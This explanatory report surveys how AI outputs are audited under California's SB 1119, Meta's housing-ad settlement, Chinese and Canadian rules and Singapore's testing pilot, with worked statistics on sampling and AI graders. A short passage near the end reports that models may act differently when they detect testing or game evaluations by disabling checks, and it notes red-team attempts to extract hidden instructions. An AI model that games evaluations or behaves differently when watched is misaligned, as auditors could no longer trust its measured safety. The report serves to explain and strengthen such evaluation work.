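California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, requires an independent audit of chatbots' safety for children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe it as the only US law that does so. California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, required operators to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm but did not require an audit.

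*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) sets unusually specific rules for the outputs of companion chatbots, which can hold humanlike conversations and meet a user's social needs. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child or discouraging a child from taking breaks. By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. From July 2027, operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot.

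The audit requirement starts later, with an operator's first audit due by 1 January 2029 or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. After that, it must have an audit every two years. It also needs one before making a substantial change that its own risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including those of most specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. A California State Assembly analysis records one group's complaint about the cost to startups.

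Although the rules cover what chatbots may say, the law defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The auditor must describe the operator's policies, any material departures from the law, and the measures against harm, including documentation of the operator's tests of those measures. The auditor has a right to see the necessary documentation but is not required to send the chatbot any messages.

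Suppose an operator tests its chatbot with 1,000 simulated conversations of ten messages each and finds no encouragement of self-harm. The auditor reads the results and reports that the operator tested its safeguards. If the safeguards weaken after 200 messages, which a lonely teenager might exchange with the chatbot in an evening, neither the operator nor the auditor would know. A careful auditor might check by opening an account as an invented 14-year-old.

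The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can demand the audit report "for cause", with reasonable redactions, but must keep it confidential. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. They can sue over failures in the protections, but not over a missing audit.

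SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. The first would apply only if AB 1405, the state's law on registering auditors, failed to take effect by January 2027. Since the governor signed AB 1405, the second version should apply. It omits the first version's rules on auditors' independence and competence, and its requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, presumably because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors. But AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for existing operators' first audit. An operator could therefore complete that audit in 2028 with an unregistered auditor.

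### Meta's housing advertisements

The settlement between the Justice Department and Meta went further than any of these American rules in that it set numerical limits on a system's outputs and had an outsider check them three times a year.

The case began in 2018 with a complaint by the federal housing department. A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides which people in it see the ad, partly by predicting who will click. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued, alleging that this software and Meta's targeting tools discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides filed a settlement with the lawsuit. Meta denied wrongdoing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using a tool that let housing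 advertisers target people who resembled their existing customers. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares a housing ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the housing ad. The comparison counts impressions (each appearance of an ad on someone's screen), so people who see many ads carry more weight in the eligible audience.

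The gap between the two is called the variance, although it isn't the variance used in statistics. For each group, the calculation takes the absolute difference between the group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and its share of the ad's impressions. It then adds the differences and halves the total. Suppose men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions, but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women. Each group is off by 10 percentage points, so the variance is half of 20, or 10%, which is the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

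Meta used the sex people gave in their profiles and estimated their race from surnames and postcodes. To reduce the variance, its system changed bids in the automatic auction that decides which ad a person sees. If an ad was reaching too few men, the system could bid more to show it to them.

In January 2023, Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on how many ads had to stay within variances of 10% and 5%, with stricter targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Meta had to meet the targets in stages, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for May to August 2024.

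| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% of ads | 93.7% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's figures matched the company's exactly. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that the reviewer had also found the company compliant in its first report. If Meta had failed, it would have had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. After two failures in a row, the dispute could have gone to court.

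The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Guidehouse had no data on individual users and calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. To check the steps that produced those totals, it ran invented data through Meta's process and looked for errors in the sampling and in the estimates of race. It found, for example, that the results were sensitive to the minimum probability required to assign someone a race. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50% because other researchers and regulators commonly use it. For other problems, such as samples that were too small, it calculated that the largest possible effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten the targets.

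Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the system. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was mostly small even without the system.

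These results support Guidehouse's finding, but less strongly than they appear to. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging across the ads that had the system switched on. Those ads were therefore likely to be close to the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes the system works as intended.

Their findings on cost don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. Guidehouse received no information on costs, so it could not have discovered this. A landlord with a fixed budget would reach a more balanced but smaller audience.

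Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if the eligible impressions are evenly split. The targets also gave every ad equal weight, however many impressions it had. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, so Meta could in theory have met a target of 81% of ads while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but an auditor who checks only the agreed numbers would have no reason to look for it.

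Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but without agreeing to public targets for them. When the researchers labelled a hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, 55–60% did, close to the 60–65% for the same ad with the system off. This is limited evidence, from one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal targets mattered.

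The settlement ended on 27 June 2026, the date the parties gave in a letter to the court reproduced by Docket Alarm. It no longer requires Meta to run the system or pay anyone to check it. It is unclear whether Meta still does either.

### Later settlements and the Federal Trade Commission

Two months later, Meta accepted outside auditing in another field. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes $18 billion in settlements that would require Meta, among other changes, to offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor would have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff, which is broader access than Guidehouse had, and would report to a committee of state attorneys general, with public summaries. Most of the obligations would last ten years, but EPIC, a privacy group, says the auditing lasts only five, so the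 states would have to find violations some other way after that.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, also uses settlements to require testing. Its best-known order on AI outputs concerns Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it. It also alleged that staff acting on false alerts had followed customers, searched them or called the police.

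The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. If the company uses another automated biometric security system, it must test the system's accuracy before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, and stop using the system if it can't control the risks to customers. Rite Aid can do these tests itself. The order requires an independent assessor only for the company's information security programme, which covers how it protects customers' data.

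## What do China, Canada and other countries require?

China makes companies assess most chatbots and file them with the government before offering them to the public. A national standard sets pass marks for the assessment. The company can run the assessment itself, and officials then test the chatbot separately. Canada requires expert review of many systems that federal departments use to make decisions about people, but the reviewers don't have to test any outputs. South Korea, Britain and Singapore encourage outside checks without requiring them.

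### Which services must file in China

China's duty comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the government issued in July 2023. An earlier draft covered every public service. The final version covers only those with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that in practice these include nearly all public chatbots and image generators. It was written by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in 2024.

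A company that offers its own model to the public must file it with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app only calls a model someone else has filed completes a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. Two lawyers, 朱 and 吕 (2026), describe the cases in between in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"). Running an unfiled open-source model on the company's own servers generally requires a full filing, while writing new instructions for a filed model generally doesn't. Retraining a filed model might require one, but the published rules don't specify how much retraining triggers the requirement. The rules don't cover tools that only a company's own staff use.

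Companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services had grown by 43% in six months, from 868. Some of this growth may be due to enforcement. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled and unregistered services among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 report that officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage, though not all of these cases were about filing.

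### The company's own test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) has been China's national standard for these assessments since November 2025. A catalogue lists it as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) and classes it as recommended, not mandatory. But a company that ignores it takes a risk, because the standard is meant to support filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

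The standard applies to the companies that provide the services, and they may run the test themselves. It also serves as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators. The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The first tests for 31 kinds of risk, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer. The tester then draws random samples. People check one sample of outputs from the first bank, and software checks another.

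The table applies the thresholds to an invented chatbot.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 of 1,000 (93%), pass |
| The same, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% | 950 of 1,000 (95%), pass |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 288 of 300 (96%), pass |
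| Refuses what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% | 18 of 300 (6%), fail |

A chatbot must meet all of the output requirements, and this one doesn't comply because it refused three more harmless questions than allowed. The last test limits these refusals so that companies can't make a chatbot safe by having it refuse almost everything.

The 90% pass mark allows a model to give harmful answers to up to one test question in ten. The failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because the test questions are about risky subjects. The standard also applies the pass mark to the model's raw output, before any filtering. The public service may therefore be safer than the score suggests, or it may only be more heavily censored.

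The bigger weakness is that the pass mark applies to the average score, so a model can fail every question on one topic and still pass. The standard requires at least 50 questions on gender discrimination, and a company could include exactly 50 in its bank of 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model gave sexist answers to all 25 and did perfectly on everything else, it would score 97.5%. In the refusal test, a bank of 500 could contain the minimum of 20 questions on gender discrimination, and a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that wrongly answered all 12 but refused the other 288 would score 96%. Sampling error matters less, although chance alone can move a score near 90% by about two percentage points.

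### What "safe" means

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first contains eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values". Some, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would be on most countries' lists. Others are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or undermining national unity. A chatbot that made a good case for multi-party elections in China could fail on these grounds, and an accurate answer about a government abuse could count as harming the national image.

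The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination, including those based on sex, age, health and region. The third covers commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and the fourth covers harm to individuals, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last group covers seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, and applies mainly to sensitive services such as medical or financial information. The list doesn't mention a model escaping its developer's control, which is central to the American frontier laws.

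The company must put at least 50 questions in the first bank for each political or discrimination risk, and at least 20 for each of the others. The questions the model should answer must also cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a chatbot must therefore answer questions about China in a way that the person marking the test finds acceptable, rather than refuse to discuss the country.

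The standard sets no maximum error rate for general accuracy. It requires technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor checks the company's documents for them. The assessment is therefore an output audit for safety and mostly a compliance audit for accuracy. This may change, as *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities had begun building a benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

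### What the authorities test

A company files its self-assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and other documents. It must also give the provincial internet regulator accounts so that officials can test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which ones.

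There is no official account of what these tests contain. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the main concern. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) summarises a Financial Times report that officials ask models about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which draws on the same report, adds that officials look at training data and safety procedures. An employee of a Hangzhou company said the tests had taken months of trial and error.

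Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as a registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators treat it more like a licence by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the interviews better. No company formally fails, but one that never satisfies the officials can't lawfully launch. Companies completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, so the process may have become quicker since those interviews. In 2024 the regulator was already struggling with the number of filings and considering closer checks for only the riskiest models.

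After launch, the company must reassess the model whenever it makes an important update, and the standard lets it do this in-house. The staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's text doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

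The public sees very little of this. The government publishes successful filings but not failed attempts. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. The developers had published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. They may well have tested the others privately, and they should have tested any public chatbot that went through filing.

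### Peer review in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not to private companies. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit. The department first fills in a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at level 2 or above need a peer review before they go into use.

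The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains who may review these systems. Levels 2 and 3 require at least one expert, and Level 4 requires at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers can be academics, researchers from civil society groups, private consultants, members of an advisory board or officials from any level of government. They normally need five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. The guide recommends choosing an outside reviewer as good practice but doesn't require it. A federal official from another department could do the review, so it isn't always a third-party audit.

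Reviewers first check whether the department filled in the questionnaire correctly, then examine its evidence on matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security. They should have access to the model "where possible", but can assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs".

Suppose a department wants software that flags benefit claims for closer investigation, and the questionnaire puts it at level 3. The department hires a statistics professor, who reads the software's bias tests and finds that they left out everyone who applied on paper. She reports this as a major issue. The department can run the tests again or write down its reasons for rejecting her advice. A senior official considers the report and the response before launch, but the guide gives the professor no power to stop it.

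The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, on the government's open-data website before the system goes into use. It can publish a summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, and it writes the summary itself in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages the department to publish its response to the review but doesn't require it.

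It is hard to tell how well departments have complied, because a list of published reviews can't show which systems should have had one and didn't. New York has the same problem with employers that post no audit. Canada's rules on publication used to be weaker. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed requiring departments to publish at least a summary of a system's review and to finish the review before launch. People consulted during the same exercise asked for open data on departments' compliance, according to the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The government amended the directive again in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

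The reviewer is supposed to catch a department that has understated its system's impact, but a department that wrongly puts its system at level 1, the lowest level, never has to appoint a reviewer.

### Voluntary checks in South Korea, Britain and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest of the three to requiring an outside check. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI must make an effort to have it verified and certified beforehand, and public bodies that use such AI must give priority to certified products. The tool that scores job applicants would probably count as high-impact, because the Act's definition includes hiring decisions. The tool's maker could sell it without a certificate but might lose government customers.

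Britain has concentrated on the supply of auditors. In September 2025 the government published a plan for third-party AI assurance that began with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills auditors need. The plan didn't require companies to hire auditors.

Singapore offers companies AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software that they can use on their own systems. In 2025 it also ran a voluntary pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The pilot included tests of real applications, which many compulsory audits in other countries don't.

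### What China and Canada leave to the company or department

A Chinese AI company writes most of its own test questions and grades the answers itself. It decides how hard the questions are, whether a borderline answer is harmful and which updates are important enough for a new test. Officials run a separate test that limits how lenient the company can be, but probably most of all on politics. Users depend much more on the company's own grading to catch sexist answers or bad medical advice.

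A Canadian department scores its own system's impact, chooses the reviewer, tests the outputs and decides what to do about the findings, with no pass mark to meet. The main pressure on it comes from publication, because journalists and rejected claimants can read at least a summary of the reviewer's findings.

Canada's directive and China's filing rules would probably not cover the hiring tool if a private employer used it. The directive applies only to federal departments, and the filing rules apply to generative services for the public, not to software that scores applicants for a company's own recruiters.

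## How do auditors test whether outputs are accurate, fair and safe?

An auditor tests outputs by taking a sample, deciding which are wrong and estimating how often the system goes wrong in use. The hard parts are finding a sample that resembles real use and graders who can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. China's standard sets sample sizes and pass marks, but most of the laws described so far leave these choices to the auditor or the company.

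Nine countries and the EU offer official guidance to third-party evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers tests that software grades automatically, but not adversarial testing, AI agents or the interpretation of results.

### From a claim to a test

Suppose a council uses a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, and the vendor advertises it as "accurate". That claim is too vague to test, so the auditor could test whether at most 5% of the chatbot's answers contain a mistake that would cost a resident money or make them miss a deadline. This criterion doesn't cover rude answers or refusals, and the auditor should say so in the report.

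The right measure depends on what the system is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring, where an employer may care more about recall (the share of strong applicants that the tool finds) or precision (the share of the tool's picks who are strong). Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong. One tool picks 200 people, including 90 of the strong ones, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 45%. Another picks 50 people, including 45 of the strong ones, so its recall is 45% and its precision is 90%. The first tool wastes recruiters' time on 110 weak applicants, while the second misses 55 strong ones.

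Next, the auditor records which system the test covers: the model's version, its hidden instructions, the documents it can search, its filters, and settings such as how long it reasons before answering. Several governments' institutes that tested models together warned, in a report published by NIST, that small differences in method, including the choice of model version, can have a large effect on results. The auditor should also test the whole system. Aerospace auditors do this, according to Davis and colleagues, because a fault that arises between components won't show up in a test of one component. For the council, this means sending questions through its public web page, with its filters and documents in place, rather than straight to the model.

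The best sample is usually a random draw from questions residents have actually asked. If nobody has used the chatbot yet, the auditor has to invent questions, which tend to be tidier than real ones. Two benefits officers could then independently write the correct answer to each question, with a third to settle disagreements. This produces a labelled test set, which becomes unreliable if the officers make mistakes, the benefit rules change, or the questions were in the model's training data.

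An auditor who adjusts the test along the way, for example by rewording instructions that the model misreads, needs separate questions for the final test. Otherwise the score partly reflects adjustments that work only on the questions used to make them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls reusing the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test.

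### How much can 400 answers show?

Suppose the chatbot gets 12 of 400 questions wrong, an error rate of 3%. A different 400 questions would have given a slightly different rate, so the auditor also calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest formula is 3% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400), which gives 1.3% to 4.7%. This formula works badly when errors are rare, so a better choice is the Wilson interval, which gives 1.7% to 5.2%.

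With a limit of 5%, the auditor's ability to rule out a failing chatbot depends on the formula, so the auditor should choose it before seeing the results. A larger sample would also help, though halving the interval's width takes about four times as many answers. With 48 errors in 1,600 answers, the rate is still 3%, but the Wilson interval narrows to between 2.3% and 4.0%.

The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It doesn't account for unrealistic questions or bad grading, and it assumes the answers are independent. Asking 40 questions ten times each produces 400 answers but reveals little about how the chatbot would handle a new question. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical approach for NIST that also estimates how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 leading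 models on three benchmarks and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Even when a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be too high. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, it would get through 300 random conversations without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

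Professional testers can underestimate how many prompts a test needs. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The co-founder of Guardrails AI, a testing firm, puts the number at about 10,000 in a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). A system with that failure rate would get through 10,000 prompts without a failure 37% of the time.

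The overall error rate can also hide a problem for one group. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions were in Polish and the chatbot got six of those wrong. Its error rate is 15% in Polish and 1.7% in everything else. The sample of Polish questions is small, but even the lower end of the interval for the Polish error rate (7% to 29%) is above the 5% limit. Auditors can also find differences that aren't there. If they compare 20 groups that all have the same true error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different at the usual 5% significance threshold. They can guard against this by choosing the groups in advance and checking any unexpected difference on a new sample.

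### When experts disagree

Auditors can usually check an answer about housing benefit against the correct one, but many outputs are a matter of judgement. Experts may disagree about whether a summary is clear or an applicant is promising. Auditors therefore often use a panel of raters and measure how far they agree, for example with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

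Agreement between raters can be very low. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six people read 400 short messages in which programmers described changes to their code, and scored how well each message captured the change on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages. For nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. In another set, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and alpha was only 0.23.

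When raters disagree this much, the error rate depends on whose opinion the auditor uses. Auditors can use a narrower criterion, such as whether a summary mentions the deadline, although this can leave out much of what makes a summary good. They can also publish the spread of the ratings alongside the average. Even a panel that agrees can be wrong, for example when recruiters share a prejudice against people with gaps in their employment.

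### Using AI to grade AI

At two minutes each, 30,000 answers would take a person 1,000 hours to grade. Many auditors therefore have a second AI model grade them, using the question, the answer and a marking guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises auditors to compare the AI model's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

This check can easily be too generous to the AI. Researchers often measure how well the AI agrees with the median score of a human panel, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. But the median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. A fairer comparison by He and colleagues took each person out of the panel in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the rest. By this standard, the best AI graders from the three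 original studies did worse overall than the people.

The AI graders still seemed to do better than people on some of the most disputed items. He and colleagues tested this by putting one of the human raters in the AI's place. For the content of code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage, so the advantage came from how the comparison worked. They also tried three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent improvement. All three tasks involve software, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so graders may do better now or in other fields.

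The same averaging effect appears in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias that tested whether chatbots answer differently depending on who is asking. The study used an AI grader to score the answers, and three people rated each of 198 answers to check the grader. The correlation between the AI's ranking and the people's was 0.56 for how technical an answer was, but only 0.42 for how helpful it was. The AI agreed with the average human score better than the people agreed with each other. The researchers say this was probably because averaging removes noise from individual ratings.

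AI graders can also be lenient, and more so towards some systems than others. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares an AI grader's scores with those given to the same samples by people who didn't know which model had produced the work. Work produced with GPT models averaged 3.85 from the AI and 3.52 from the people. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. A buyer who relied on the AI grader would therefore think GPT's lead was 0.29 points, more than twice the 0.12 points in the people's scores.

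Adding a second AI grader doesn't necessarily help, because both may make the same mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small models agreed with each other more than either did with people. The models' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores, and both models graded too generously. Larger models may well be better graders, but agreement between them doesn't prove accuracy either.

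If the auditor knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the result. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 850 are right and 150 wrong. The AI grader passes 98% of the right answers (833) and, mistakenly, 40% of the wrong ones (60). It passes 893 in total, so the error rate appears to be 10.7% when it is really 15%. The auditor doesn't know the true rate, but can work backwards:

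share of right answers = (0.893 − 0.40) ÷ (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.85

The 98% and 40% have to come from a second sample that both people and the AI have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both samples. Suppose the second sample contains only 30 wrong answers, and the grader passes 12 of them. The true share of wrong answers it passes could be about 25% to 58%, and that uncertainty alone would put the chatbot's error rate between 12% and 22%. An auditor who published only "10.7%, based on 1,000 answers" would give a false impression of precision.

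### Changing one trait at a time

To test for discrimination, an auditor can submit pairs of inputs that differ in one trait. For the hiring tool, the auditor could take 200 applications, copy each one, and change the date of birth so that a 34-year-old becomes 58. Suppose the older version gets a lower score in 60 pairs, a higher score in 20 and the same score in 120. If age made no difference, lower and higher scores would be about equally common, and a split of 60 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. The auditor doesn't need to know which applicants would be good at the job for this test.

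Some tools give the same application slightly different scores on different runs, so the auditor should first submit identical copies to see how much the scores vary.

The method's weakness is that a trait is usually linked to other details in an application. A 58-year-old probably left university in the 1990s and has had more jobs than a younger applicant. If the tool ignores dates of birth but marks down anyone who graduated before 2000, changing only the date of birth will not reveal the bias. If the auditor changes the graduation date and work history too, it is hard to separate the effects of age and experience. Names cause a similar problem, because a name that suggests ethnicity may also suggest age or social class. An impact ratio calculated from real applicants would show that the tool selects older people at a lower rate, but not why, so a good audit uses both methods.

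### Trying to make the system fail

In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, the auditor acts like a user trying to make the system do something wrong. Such attempts would probably not appear in a random sample of ordinary questions. In Singapore, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs and its hidden instructions. Another firm, AIDX, wrote prompts meant to provoke a Malaysian customer-service chatbot into offending religious and racial sensitivities, as the AI Verify Foundation reports.

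A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less, because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded. The auditor should therefore report how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, what methods they used and what they knew about the system. The success rate of attacks also doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 attacks work, far fewer than 5% of ordinary users may see a harmful answer, but anyone who copies one of those 50 attacks might get a harmful answer every time.

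How a model behaves during a test can also make the results misleading. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may also use loopholes to score well without solving the task, for example by looking up the answers online or disabling a check they would fail. It recommends reading transcripts as well as scores, since a model that uses loopholes can still have a high average score.

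### Third-party tests of 17 applications

Singapore's 2025 pilot is one of the most detailed public accounts of outsiders testing AI applications in real use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's digital agency, brought together 17 organisations and 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and software for screening job candidates. Twelve were for internal users, and 12 had a person involved in their workflow. The rules required external testers to test the application, not only its model, and to run technical tests rather than check procedures.

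Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five applications, compared with simulated edge cases for ten, application-specific test data for nine and adversarial testing for seven. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. AI graders were common, with 13 or 14 uses (the report gives both figures), and most testers checked them extensively against human judgement.

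The hospital's software read a patient's reports and recommended follow-up care based on medical guidelines. At first, the test covered only the final summary and recommendation. The testing firm, Softserve, added two checks on the software's intermediate steps. It compared the facts the software had extracted with a doctor's version, then ran those facts through the guidelines' decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could tell whether the software had misread the reports or misapplied the guidelines. A general score for summary quality can miss this kind of error because it may give the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy no more weight than any other detail.

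Testers typically used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks. A few hundred cases are enough to find common errors but can't rule out failures much rarer than 1%, which could still be serious in a hospital.

The organisers of Singapore's pilot never asked for the test results, so it provides good evidence of how testers work but none of how safe the 17 applications were. Participants called for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Singapore made the scheme permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD lists as ongoing.

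### What does a "hallucination rate" measure?

A correct percentage can mislead people who don't know what it is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" from a test of factual knowledge. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, which many readers would misread as meaning that the model gets most facts wrong.

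Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer). It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although only 20% of all its responses are wrong. The table compares this model (A) with two other invented ones.

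| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of questions answered | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
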